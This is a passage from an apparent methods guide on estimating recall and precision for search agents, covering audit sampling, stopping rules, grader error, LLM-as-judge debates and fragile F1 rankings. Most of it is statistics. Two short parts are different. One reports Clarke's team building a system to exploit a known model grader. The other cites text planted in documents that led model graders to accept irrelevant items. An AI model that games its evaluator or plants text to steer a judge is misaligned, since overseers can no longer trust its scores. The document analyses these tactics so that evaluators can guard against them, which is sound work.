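Recall estimates from small audits also tend to be too high on average. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, works through a search that returned 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 among 100,000 others, so that true recall is 25%. The auditor samples 100 of the documents that the search didn't return. On average 3 of them are relevant, but the number varies:

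| Relevant documents in the sample | How often this happens | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 or more | 18% | 17% or less |

An unlucky sample can lower the estimate by only a few points, but a lucky one can raise it to 100%. Webber puts the average estimate at 31%. This gives people who audit their own searches a reason to keep the sample small, since a small sample is less likely to contain a missed document.

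The lopsided spread also makes the textbook interval unreliable, because that interval extends equally far above and below the estimate. For one team in a TREC test of legal search, with an estimated recall of 78%, the textbook method gave an interval of 49% to 107%. Webber instead recommends working out which numbers of relevant documents in the returned and unreturned parts are plausible given the samples, drawing many pairs of these numbers at random, and calculating recall for each pair. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which for this team is 45% to 93%. In simulations of legal searches, the textbook intervals contained the true recall 86% of the time, below the intended 95%, while the recommended intervals contained it 95% of the time.

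If the returned list is also too long to check in full, the evaluator has to divide the checks between returned and unreturned documents. Webber found that spending 20% of the checks on returned documents and 80% on the others gave close to the narrowest recall interval over a range of conditions, but a rougher estimate of precision. The grader has already judged everything that agents A, B and C returned, so every further check can go to documents outside the pool.

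An evaluator can also estimate recall by drawing one sample from the whole collection, including the items the agent returned, and measuring what share of the correct items in the sample the agent found. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses a test of this kind by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. An expert judged a random 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. An older machine-learning process had found 64% of these (interval 52% to 75%), and a generative AI tool had found 88% (interval 78% to 94%). The interval for the older process is 23 points wide, even with 1,000 documents judged, because only the 73 relevant ones are used to estimate recall.

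The gap between the tools was also less meaningful than it looked, because junior lawyers had filtered only the older tool's output, rejecting about a third of what the expert accepted. Cormack and Grossman calculate 64% for the older tool and 60% for the AI tool with that filter on both, and 97% and 88% with it on neither.

### Stopping when a sample looks good

People often decide when to end a search by repeatedly estimating recall from a sample and stopping the first time the estimate reaches a target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this practice overstates recall, because the search can stop when the estimate is high by chance. Suppose the target is 50% and the reviewers have set aside ten random relevant documents as a test. If they stop when the search finds the fifth, true recall averages only about 45%.

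Repeated elusion tests have the same flaw. If a developer reruns an agent until an audit sample turns up no missed items, each new audit is another chance to get that result by luck. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari hold that once an audit's verdicts have influenced the search, they can serve only as development data, and the next claim about recall needs a fresh sample.

Lewis and colleagues offer a rule that avoids the problem. The reviewers set aside a random sample of relevant documents before the search and fix in advance how many of them the search must reach. For 95% confidence in a recall of at least 80%, the numbers are:

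| Relevant documents set aside | Number the search must find |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

With a test set of 14 relevant documents, the search has to find all of them, because a search with exactly 80% recall would do so 4.4% of the time (0.8^14), just under the permitted 5%. A small test set takes little work to build but forces the search to go on much longer than the 80% target requires. In simulations on a collection of news stories, Lewis and colleagues found that larger sets usually reduced the total work. For one topic, the worst of 100 trials took 14 times as much work with 14 documents as with 30. Larger sets did not help on a topic so rare that finding each relevant document at random meant reviewing about 410 irrelevant ones. Searches for open-ended lists of companies seem closer to that rare topic than to the others.

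### When there is no list to sample from

An audit can only estimate missed items in the collection it sampled. For the literature survey *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found that 7 belonged in the survey. The survey estimates that about 21 more remain among the excluded papers nobody reread, for a screening recall of 98.6%. The survey notes that this estimate doesn't cover papers the searches never returned, and that all the searches were in English.

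A search agent on the open web is in that position from the start. The evaluator needs a substitute for the missing list, and each possible one leaves something out:

| Substitute | For the semiconductor request | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An official register | Firms registered as makers of specialised machinery | Firms registered under another activity |
| An expert's list | Suppliers that a purchasing manager in Penang can name | Suppliers to other factories |
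| An unrelated route | Names from customs records or job advertisements for equipment engineers | Firms that neither import nor hire |
| A complete check of a small part | Every tenant of five randomly chosen industrial parks | Firms outside industrial parks |

*ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) used complete checking. Its software suggests links between sentences in two documents, such as a peer reviewer's criticism and the sentence in the paper it refers to. Human annotators accepted 57% of the links that only a combination of a search model and a language model suggested, and 30% of those that only the search model suggested. They also judged a random sample of the sentence pairs that neither method had suggested and accepted 6% of them, but they did not judge the remaining pairs.

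The team therefore labelled every link in about 10% of the data, which gave 102 links in peer reviews and 80 in news articles. The combination had a recall of 59% on reviews and 77% on news, compared with 28% and 57% for the search model alone. With 102 links, the 59% estimate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and more if links in the same document tend to be found or missed together. Sampling companies by industrial park would have the same problem. Neighbouring firms often resemble each other, so twenty companies from each of five parks would give a less precise estimate than one company from each of a hundred parks.

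### Scoring an agent against an independent list

The other three substitutes all produce a list of correct items independently of the agents. Suppose a researcher collects company names from customs records without using a search engine, and the grader checks each one against the written rules and finds that 50 qualify. After merging the names with agent A's list, the evaluator finds that A returned 30 of those 50.

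recall on the list = 30 / 50 = 60%

The Wilson interval for recall is 46% to 72%. Agent A returned 80 correct companies, so a recall of 60% implies that about 133 exist, and the interval implies a total between 110 and 173.

The division is the same as in the fish example, with the researcher's list as the second catch. This list is a better second catch than the results from agents B and C because they search the web much as A does and probably overlook many of the same firms, while a customs form exists whether or not a company has a website.

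The list still has to be independent of the agent's search. It isn't independent if the expert prepares it by asking a chatbot. It also isn't independent if the agent finds the researcher's register online and copies it, so the evaluator should check the pages the agent opened. The list can be incomplete and even quite short, although a short list gives a wide interval. The evaluator can add the 20 companies that A missed to the answer key afterwards, but if A's developers then tune the agent on them, the next measurement needs a new list.

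### How a biased list misleads

The Wilson interval allows for chance and nothing else. Suppose 160 correct companies exist, of which 100 are well known and 60 are obscure. Agent A found 70 of the well-known ones and 10 of the obscure ones, so its true recall is 50%. A random list would give about the right figure, like a random answer key, but lists of 50 from other sources would not:

| Source of the list | Well-known companies | Obscure companies | Found by A, on average | Measured recall |
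|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trade directory | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| A provincial business register | 10 | 40 | 14 | 27% |

Collecting more names from a biased source narrows the interval without correcting the bias. With 50 names, the directory's interval of 46% to 72% happens to include the true value of 50%. With 200 names from the same kind of directory and 120 found, the interval would shrink to 53% to 67% and exclude it. A list of 200 names would require a market larger than this example's 160 companies, but the arithmetic is the same.

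Splitting the result by group shows the problem. Against the trade directory, A might find 28 of the 40 well-known companies, or 70%, and 2 of the 10 obscure ones, or 20%. The evaluator can't combine these into one correct figure without knowing how many obscure companies exist, and that number is unknown. But a customer who cares about small workshops learns much more from the 20% than from the combined 60%, even though an interval based on ten companies runs from 6% to 51%. The split also shows which group needs more names.

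Using two lists with opposite biases is better than lengthening one. If A finds 60% of the firms in the directory and 27% of those in the provincial register, its overall recall probably lies between those figures, provided the lists really are biased in opposite directions. Two similar percentages would be more reassuring, though both lists could still omit the same kind of firm.

### More agents or more auditing

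A fixed number of checks can be used to find more items or to learn how many are missing. Chang and Zhang compare the two uses for a conference that can obtain 200 more expert reviews. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 acceptable papers on average. An audit of 192 unread submissions would find at least 36, if the AI reviewers' finds are not negatively related, and would also measure the number missed. However, the audit would use almost all 200 expert reviews, while the fourth AI reviewer would need them only for its new nominations, which could be far fewer.

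The result is the opposite for the semiconductor request. If the agents missed 29 companies among a million, 200 random checks would find one of them less than 1% of the time. If the checks found none, we could conclude only that the agents missed no more than about 15,000. A fourth agent of the same kind could add up to 19 correct companies on average. If about 60% of its new finds are correct, as with the companies that only one of the first three agents returned, finding those 19 would take about 32 checks.

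The remaining 168 checks are best used to build an independent list. If 30% of the names from a register or customs file qualify, 168 checks produce a list of about 50 correct companies, enough for an interval like the one above. It makes sense to build this list before buying the fourth agent, because the result may settle whether to buy one and which kind. If A, B and C together found 48 of the 50, another agent has little left to find, at least among companies like those on the list. If they found 35, and most of the other 15 publish only in Vietnamese, the money should go to an agent that searches in Vietnamese.

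## How the grader's errors change both measures

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. The grader is a person or a language model, and both make mistakes when judging whether a company qualifies. Agent A's 80 correct companies, the 104 in the pool and the misses in an audit sample all depend on these judgments.

### How far people agree

TREC's assessors often disagree, and Voorhees (2000) tested whether this undermines TREC's results in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. The person who wrote each question judged its documents first. Two other assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents that the writer had judged relevant and 200 that the writer had judged irrelevant. Voorhees divided the number of documents that both people judged relevant by the number that at least one judged relevant. This overlap would be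 1 for perfect agreement, but it was 0.42 and 0.49 between the writer and the other two assessors.

A reanalysis of the same data, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), puts the overlap across the whole pool lower still, at about 0.30 and 0.35. The samples had included most of the accepted documents but only about one in seven of the rejected ones. For the author and the first of the other assessors, the pool divided as follows:

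| | Other assessor accepts | Other assessor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Author accepts** | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| **Author rejects** | 4.8% | 87.0% |

These two people agreed on 91% of the documents, although the second accepted only about half of what the first had accepted. Nearly all of the agreement concerned irrelevant documents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

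kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who accepted 8.2% and 9.0% of the documents at random would agree on 84% of them, so kappa here is only 0.44.

The ranking of search systems barely changed when Voorhees replaced one assessor's judgments with another's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.938, so about 3 in every 100 pairs of systems swapped order. According to TREC, similar results held for other sets of questions, other scores and other types of assessor. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, and individual quirks tend to average out over dozens of questions.

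The percentages themselves are much less stable. Voorhees found that one assessor's choices, scored as search results against another's, reach about 65% precision at 65% recall, which *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) describes as a practical upper bound on performance. Two careful graders of the semiconductor list should agree more often, because whether a company runs a factory in Malaysia is more factual than whether an article is relevant. But the evaluator has only one question, so grading errors can't average out across questions.

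Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on a newer TREC test with 43 short search queries and four grades of relevance. Eight researchers did the new judging, two for each query. They agreed with the original assessors even less than Voorhees's assessors had agreed with each other, partly because the queries came without explanations. For a query about speech disorders in cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a worried sibling and the other a reader with medical training. The overall ranking of systems changed little, with a tau of about 0.88 to 0.90. Systems based on language models or trained on their output moved most. The best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80, close to the 0.81 that the new judges' own choices scored against the original judgments, so a higher score might only show that a system had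 learned one assessor's opinions.

Parry and colleagues also had judges grade three of the queries with a fixed description of what the searcher wanted, and conclude that such a description reduces ambiguity. This supports writing inclusion rules before grading, but rules don't prevent every mistake. In a study cited in the 2012 reanalysis, more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors, and Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, note that the same judge can decide differently at different times.

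### Language models as graders

A grader can reject a correct item or accept a wrong one. Sensitivity is the share of correct items that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong items that it rejects. In practice, a careful person judges which items are correct.

Early language models were poor at recognizing relevant documents. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with TREC assessors. The model agreed with the assessors on 90% of the documents they had rejected but on only 50% of those they had accepted. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) reports better results on 3,000 question-document pairs. With one of the 32 prompts tested, a language model rejected 44% of the documents, while the assessors rejected 33%. The assessors agreed with 94% of its acceptances and 68% of its rejections.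 These figures imply a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of about 90%.

Newer models are lenient on some tasks and strict on others. *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track* (2026) reports that in a large comparison at TREC in 2024, the models accepted more than the human assessors did. But *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) found OpenAI's o3 too strict when it judged whether images matched descriptions. It rejected about a third of the pairs that an expert accepted, and it was stricter on this dataset than on another one with the same prompt. An evaluator therefore has to measure a model's error rates for each task. Models are still attractive because they are cheap, and o3 labelled 6,554 pairs for about six dollars.

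The TREC comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues is the main evidence for letting models replace human graders. A program called UMBRELA used a language model to grade the results of 75 search systems, and human assessors graded the results for 27 of the questions. The two sets of grades produced rankings of the systems with a tau of 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's judgments could replace fully manual judgments for measuring how well whole systems perform, and that adding people to the process brought no obvious benefit.

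Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected this conclusion. Some of the 75 systems were much worse than the rest, and any grader can tell such systems apart, which raises the correlation. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, meaning that the two graders ranked 24% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. Agreement matters most among the best systems because new research usually has to show an improvement over them.

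Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit the grader. It collected results from 15 preliminary searches and used GPT-4o to pick the passages that a model would judge relevant. It ranked fifth when the model graded the results and 28th when human assessors did. In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz then reordered every system's results using UMBRELA's judgments. Tau fell to 0.63 overall and to 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the model as grader, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human graders.

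Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2025) takes the same side. As Clarke and Dietz quote it, the paper argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem. A program that could reliably decide what is relevant could be used as the search engine, and it would then give itself a perfect score. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) lends this some support. It used programs built to reorder search results as graders, and two families of them agreed with TREC assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did in about 40% of comparisons.

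These objections have reasonable replies. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise could explain some of the differences among the top systems, since people judged only 27 questions. They don't show how well two human assessors would have agreed on the order of the same 20 systems, and Parry and colleagues' results suggest that people also find the best systems hard to tell apart. The simulation is also an extreme case, because every system in it contains the exact grader that scores it. But the possibility of noise only makes the evidence inconclusive, and Clarke's entry shows that a single team can exploit a known grader.

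Most practical work now combines human and model judgments. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees, Soboroff and a colleague, 2025) describes a method that uses a model's predictions to choose which documents people should judge, then uses their verdicts to improve the predictions. It beat the alternatives at almost every budget tested. In 2026, TREC Auto-Judge invited teams to submit automated graders, which the organisers planned to compare with human assessments after that year's conference.

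### The effect on precision

Suppose the evaluator's grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. It accepts 68 of agent A's 80 correct companies and 2 of the 20 wrong ones. These are averages, and a particular run would vary a little. The grader accepts 70 companies in total, so A's precision of 80% reads as 70%. For any true precision,

measured precision = sensitivity × true precision + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true precision)

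With this grader, measured precision is 0.10 + 0.75 × true precision:

| True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 81% |

The grader's errors raise the scores of poor agents and lower the scores of good ones. They also shrink every difference between agents by a quarter, so B's lead over A falls from 3.3 points to 2.5. The agents' ranking stays the same as long as the error rates are the same for every agent.

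Solving the equation for true precision gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

true precision = (measured precision + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For agent A this is (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero, because the grader accepts wrong items as often as correct ones and its verdicts contain no information. The formula can also give a precision above 100%. If the grader accepted 95 of an agent's 100 companies, the corrected precision would be 113%, which would suggest that the error rates don't apply to that list, although chance can also push an estimate slightly above 100%.

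### Measuring the error rates with human verdicts

The correction is more useful for long lists than for A's 100 companies, since a person can check all of those. For example, the model might accept 2,100 of the 3,000 companies that the earlier agent returned. A person who can't see the model's verdicts then judges a random 100 of the 3,000 and finds 80 correct. The model had accepted 68 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20, which gives the sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 90%.

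These rates are estimates. By the Wilson formula, 68 out of 80 is consistent with a sensitivity of 76% to 91%. With everything else fixed, the corrected precision is 91% if sensitivity is 76%, and 74% if sensitivity is 91%. Uncertainty in both rates gives the corrected precision a margin of error of about 9 points either way, compared with about 8 points when the evaluator ignores the model and uses only the person's 100 verdicts. The Rogan-Gladen correction works better if the evaluator already has error rates from a much larger set of human verdicts on similar items.

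Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a small human sample. It takes the model's result for the whole list and adds the average difference between the person and the model on the sample:

estimated precision = share the model accepts in the whole list + (share the person accepts in the sample − share the model accepts in the sample)

Here this is 70% + (80% − 70%) = 80%. The method doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity, and it doesn't assume that error rates from another dataset apply. The only uncertainty comes from the sampled differences. If the person and the model disagree on a share d of the sample, and the net difference between them is b, the margin is

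1.96 × √((d − b²) / n)

where n is the size of the sample. With 14 disagreements in 100 and a net difference of 10 points, the margin is 7 points. If they disagreed on only 3 companies in 100, it would be between 3 and 4 points, so the benefit depends heavily on how good the model is. A weaker model still helps if its result gets less weight, and the best weight for this example brings the margin down to about 6 points.

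The evaluator can get a slightly better estimate by waiting until the model has finished grading to choose which companies a person checks. In this example, 97% of the companies the model accepts are correct, as are 40% of those it rejects. Because correctness is much less certain among the rejected companies, they should get more than their 30% share of the checks. If the person checks 50 random companies from each group and finds these same rates, the estimated precision is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.80.

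| How the evaluator uses 100 human verdicts | Margin of error on an estimate of 80% |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same 100 | 9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the best weight on the model | 6 points |
| 50 verdicts on accepted companies and 50 on rejected ones | 5 points |

The last method is as precise as about 230 human verdicts used alone.

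These methods estimate what the person would have concluded after reading the whole list, so they cannot correct that person's own mistakes. To reduce those mistakes, two people can judge the sample separately and a third can settle their disagreements. How often the two disagree also indicates how reliable the human verdicts are.

### The effect on recall

The same errors can have little effect on recall. Suppose the 38 wrong companies on the three lists are all different, and the grader judges each company once, after the evaluator has merged the lists. On average it accepts 88.4 of the 104 correct companies in the pool and 3.8 of the 38 wrong ones, or 92.2 in total. A's measured pooled recall is then 70/92.2, or 76%, and its true pooled recall is 77%.

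The rejected companies disappear from the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion, so they cancel. Only the false acceptances cause a difference, and there are few of them. The effects on the other figures for the running example are as follows:

| Measure | With correct verdicts | With this grader |
|---|---|---|
| A's precision | 80% | 70% |
| A's pooled recall | 77% | 76% |
| A's leave-one-out recall | 65% | 63% |
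| Estimated total from A and B | 118 | 105 |
| A's recall from that total | 68% | 66% |
| Chao's estimate of the total | 132 | 119 |
| A's recall from Chao's estimate | 61% | 59% |

The estimated totals change much more than the recalls. The grader accepts 70 of A's companies, 43.5 of B's and 28.9 of the 34 that both found, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 70 × 43.5 / 28.9 = 105. If the grader's only errors were rejecting correct companies, the estimate would have fallen 15%, from 118 to 100. False acceptances raise it by 5%, because each one lengthens a list without adding to the overlap.

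The November 2026 test on the Riemann hypothesis proof showed the same inflation, by a factor of one over the precision of the list with false matches. Takamatsu and colleagues compare these matches to the "ghost" animals that ecologists record when a genetic test misreads a sample. Each ghost counts as a new animal and is never caught again. When both lists contain false acceptances, the two factors multiply. The increase is small here because about 97% of the companies that the grader accepts from A's list are correct, and about 98% of those from B's. It would be far larger for agents with low precision or a lenient grader.

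The cancellation depends on the grader judging a shared company the same way on both lists. If it judges each list separately and its errors are independent, it accepts a shared company on both lists only 72% of the time (0.85²). The overlap then falls to 24.6 companies and the estimated total rises to 124. Judging each company once, after merging the lists, avoids this and takes less work. The estimate falls if the grader accepts a wrong company that both agents returned, because that company adds to the overlap.

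Mixing graders also prevents cancellation. If people had established the total of 118 but a model judged A's list, A's recall would be 70/118, or 59%, compared with 68% if people had judged both. The evaluator should use the same grader for both parts of the fraction, or correct each count. The Rogan-Gladen formula also works on counts:

correct items = (accepted items − (1 − specificity) × judged items) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

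For A this gives (70 − 10)/0.75 = 80, and for the 34 companies shared with B it gives (28.9 − 3.4)/0.75 = 34.

### False alarms in an audit

A grader's sensitivity matters most in the pool, where most companies are correct, but specificity matters far more in an audit sample, where nearly all of them are wrong. Suppose the evaluator samples 3,000 of the million companies that no agent returned, and 3 of them are correct. This implies that the agents missed 1,000 companies in total and that the pool's recall is 9%. A grader with 99% specificity would also mark about 30 of the 2,997 wrong companies as correct. With about 33 companies marked correct, the evaluator would conclude that the agents missed 11,000 and that the pool's recall is 0.9%.

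Subtracting the expected 30 false alarms doesn't work well here, because their number varies by about 11 either way from sample to sample, which is several times the 3 real misses. The evaluator would also have to know the specificity very accurately, since a grader with 98.9% specificity would produce 33 false alarms from a sample with no misses. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human verdicts on wrong companies.

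Having a person check the 33 flagged companies is much easier and takes under three hours at five minutes each. This removes the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are the misses that the model overlooked. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the model would flag 2.55 of the 3 real misses on average, and the estimate would be 850 missed companies instead of 1,000.

A grader's error rates on the agents' lists don't apply to the audit. Most of the wrong companies an agent returns are near misses, such as distributors or firms with only a sales office, and a grader will accept some of them. It will hardly ever accept an unrelated company, such as a bakery. Specificity could therefore be 90% on the agents' lists but above 99.9% on companies drawn at random. That second figure could fall if the evaluator samples only from machinery firms.

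The contrast may also explain why lenient assessors disrupted the ranking of systems and strict ones did not in simulations by Carterette and Soboroff, which the 2012 reanalysis describes. Relevant documents were rare in TREC's pools, so a small rise in the rate of false acceptances could add as many documents to the answer key as a large rise in the rate of misses would remove.

### Errors that do not cancel

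All of these calculations assume that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on every agent's list and on every kind of company.

A grader's errors can favour an agent that shares its model or sources. Suppose agent A runs on the same language model as the grader, and both tend to mistake sales offices for service centres. The grader might then accept 15 of A's 20 wrong companies instead of 2. A's measured precision rises to 83%, above B's 72.5%, even though B's list is more precise. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the average error rates, so it makes the error worse, raising A's estimated precision to 97%.

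Search agents are especially prone to this problem because many check their own candidates with a language model before returning them. If the evaluator uses the same model with a similar prompt, the grader will mostly repeat the agent's verdicts. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Balog and colleagues showing that model graders favour search systems based on language models. Shared sources have a similar effect even when the models differ. If the agent and the grader both rely on a trade directory that still lists a closed factory, both will accept the factory.

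Agents often explain why each item belongs on the list, and a confident explanation can influence the grader. Clarke and Dietz cite a study in which models labelled irrelevant documents as relevant because of text planted in them. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the grader only the company's name and the rules, and by fetching the evidence separately. Removing the agent's name and formatting also stops the grader from recognising whose list it is judging. These steps don't protect against planted text in web pages, so a person should check some of the accepted items.

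**Obscure items.** A grader is more likely to miss the proof for a small workshop with one page in Vietnamese than for a well-known manufacturer. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of the well-known correct companies, 50% of the obscure ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Agent A found 70 well-known and 10 obscure companies, and a new agent, E, finds 40 of each. Both also return 20 wrong companies. If 160 correct companies exist, 100 well known and 60 obscure, the two agents are equally good:

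| | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 80% | 80% |
| Measured precision | 74% | 60% |
| True recall | 50% | 50% |
| Recall if the grader judged every company | 57% | 46% |

The grader would accept only about 125 of the 160 correct companies, and most of those it rejects are obscure. This raises A's recall and lowers E's, even though E is the one that finds the companies other searches miss. The 2012 reanalysis found a related pattern among human assessors. A document's rank in search systems strongly predicted whether two assessors would disagree about it, so error rates vary with an item's prominence.

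The remedy in all three cases is to measure the error rates separately for each agent, and for well-known and obscure items, even though this splits the human-judged sample into smaller groups. Someone who reads Vietnamese would have to judge the Vietnamese pages.

Adding more model graders does not fix these errors. Suppose some companies' websites say only "regional office and service", and 60% of these companies have a qualifying service centre. Graders that see only that phrase have to treat the companies alike, so they are wrong about 40% if they accept them all and 60% if they reject them all. Chang and Zhang prove more generally that the minimum error rate is the same for any number of graders that see items through the same representation. They also prove that the graders' accuracy can't be determined from their verdicts. The verdicts on the "regional office" companies would be the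 same whether all or none of them qualified.

Some methods estimate each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among graders, without human verdicts. Chang and Zhang point out that these methods assume the graders err independently, which the graders' verdicts can't confirm. Models do seem to grade alike. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay marking, found that models agreed with each other more than with human markers in almost all comparisons.

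*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a test of systems that write answers from retrieved documents. TREC had both human assessors and a group of models from several developers judge relevance. Using several models can remove mistakes that only one of them makes, but only human verdicts can expose a mistake that all the models share.

### What a single agreement figure leaves out

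For NewsCatcher's first benchmark, team members tagged results as relevant or irrelevant, and the company fine-tuned a large language model as the grader until it reached 92% accuracy against those tags. NewsCatcher gives no other figure for the grader's reliability, and very different graders could have the same accuracy.

Suppose half of the tagged results were relevant. A grader that accepts every relevant result and wrongly accepts 16% of the irrelevant ones is 92% accurate. So is a grader that rejects every irrelevant result and misses 16% of the relevant ones. The published precision of NewsCatcher's own product was 43.7%, which would correspond to very different true values:

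| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | True precision if the measured figure is 43.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 92% | 33% |
| 92% | 92% | 92% | 42% |
| 84% | 100% | 92% | 52% |

The proportion of tagged results that are relevant matters too. If it had been 92%, a program that accepted everything would have scored 92%. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, compared its automatic verdicts with those of human annotators. In two experiments they agreed on 94.4% and 98.7% of the items for one measure, but kappa was 0.26 and −0.01. Nearly all the items were positive, and the software and the annotators seldom picked out the same negative ones. Kappa depends on a handful of items here, so the low values don't prove that the software was bad, but 98.7% agreement is very little evidence of whether it can recognise a negative.

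Agreement on individual items also doesn't show how well a grader ranks systems. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) tested automatic graders on systems that help readers judge the trustworthiness of news. The grader agreed with people at similar rates on two tasks, 82% of items (kappa 0.47) and 87% (kappa 0.50), but tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.68 on the first task and 0.87 on the second.

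NewsCatcher's post doesn't say whether the 92% was measured on results that the model had not seen during fine-tuning, which could make a large difference. It also doesn't report how often two team members gave the same result the same tag, so a reader can't tell whether 92% is close to the best any grader could achieve. The tagged results may also have come mostly from NewsCatcher's own product, in which case the grader may be less accurate on competitors' results. The company could settle most of these questions by publishing four counts for each product: relevant results accepted and rejected, and irrelevant results accepted and rejected, all from a sample the model had not trained on.

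## Comparing agents and reporting the results

A customer choosing between search agents may only need to know which one finds more, not any agent's true recall. NewsCatcher takes this view in its March 2026 post, saying that the limitation of an incomplete pool "applies equally to all providers" and that comparisons between products therefore remain meaningful.

The ratio of two agents' recall on a single question does not depend on how many correct items exist. Suppose agent X returns 200 items, of which 100 are correct, and agent Y returns 60, of which 55 are correct. X's recall is 1.82 times Y's whether 105 correct items exist or 10,000. *Synthesizing Products for Online Catalogs* (2011) uses the same ratio for two algorithms that match product data. It compares them at the same precision, so the one that returns more matches also found more correct ones.

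But NewsCatcher's main score is F1, and the unknown total does not cancel out of F1. The formula adds it to the length of each agent's list, and the lists have different lengths:

| Correct items that exist | X's F1 | Y's F1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.656 | 0.667 | Y |
| 112 | 0.641 | 0.640 | X |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.31 | X |

When few correct items exist, X's 100 wrong items make up a large part of the denominator of its F1. As the number of correct items grows, list length matters less and F1 depends mostly on how many correct items each agent found. If X and Y share 50 correct items and the evaluator tests no other agent, the pool contains 105 correct items and Y has the higher F1. If there were seven more correct items that both agents missed, X would have the higher F1.

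An evaluator can test whether a particular F1 ranking is safe. Let c1 and n1 be the correct and returned items of the agent that found more correct items, and c2 and n2 those of the other agent. The agent with more correct items leads on F1 whenever the total is above

(c2 × n1 − c1 × n2) / (c1 − c2)

Agents X and Y have equal F1 scores if the total number of correct answers is 111. If the total at which two agents tie is smaller than the pool of known correct answers, no number of missing items can reverse their order. Agents A and B tie at a total of 7, which is smaller than the pool, so A beats B on F1 at any possible total.

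NewsCatcher's lead over Exa passes the same test, since the threshold is about 600 events and the pool has 6,025. The incomplete pool probably makes that lead look too small in relative terms. If twice as many events existed, NewsCatcher's F1 score would be 0.49 instead of 0.705, and Exa's would be 0.18 instead of 0.317.

The order of Manus and Parallel in the same table is much less secure. Their F1 scores are 0.104 and 0.103, and their order reverses if the pool holds fewer than about 5,660 events. At least 717 of the events in the pool came from Exa alone. Without Exa in the test, the pool would have held at most 5,308 events, and Parallel would have ranked just above Manus even though neither product's results had changed. Readers notice which product is third in a ranked table, even though a difference of 0.001 is too small to be a reason to choose one over the other.

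F1 also doesn't show whether an agent mostly misses correct answers or mostly returns wrong ones. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers use recall estimates, gives the example of one query with 70% recall and 20% precision and another with 20% recall and 70% precision. Both have an F1 of 31%, but the customer who wants every manufacturer would find the query with 70% recall far more useful.

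### When some pools are less complete than others

Average recall over several questions can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose the evaluator asks agents X and Y to list the regional airports of one country and the caterers in one city. The pool contains every airport but only a quarter of the caterers.

| | Airports | Caterers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items in the pool | 20 | 50 | |
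| X's pooled recall | 10/20 = 50% | 40/50 = 80% | 65% |
| Y's pooled recall | 16/20 = 80% | 20/50 = 40% | 60% |
| Correct items that exist | 20 | 200 | |
| X's true recall | 10/20 = 50% | 40/200 = 20% | 35% |
| Y's true recall | 16/20 = 80% | 20/200 = 10% | 45% |

X leads on pooled recall and Y leads on true recall. The two measures would rank X and Y the same way if both pools were missing the same share of correct items. There is no reason to expect that, because official lists cover airports well, while many caterers have little more than a phone number and a social media page.

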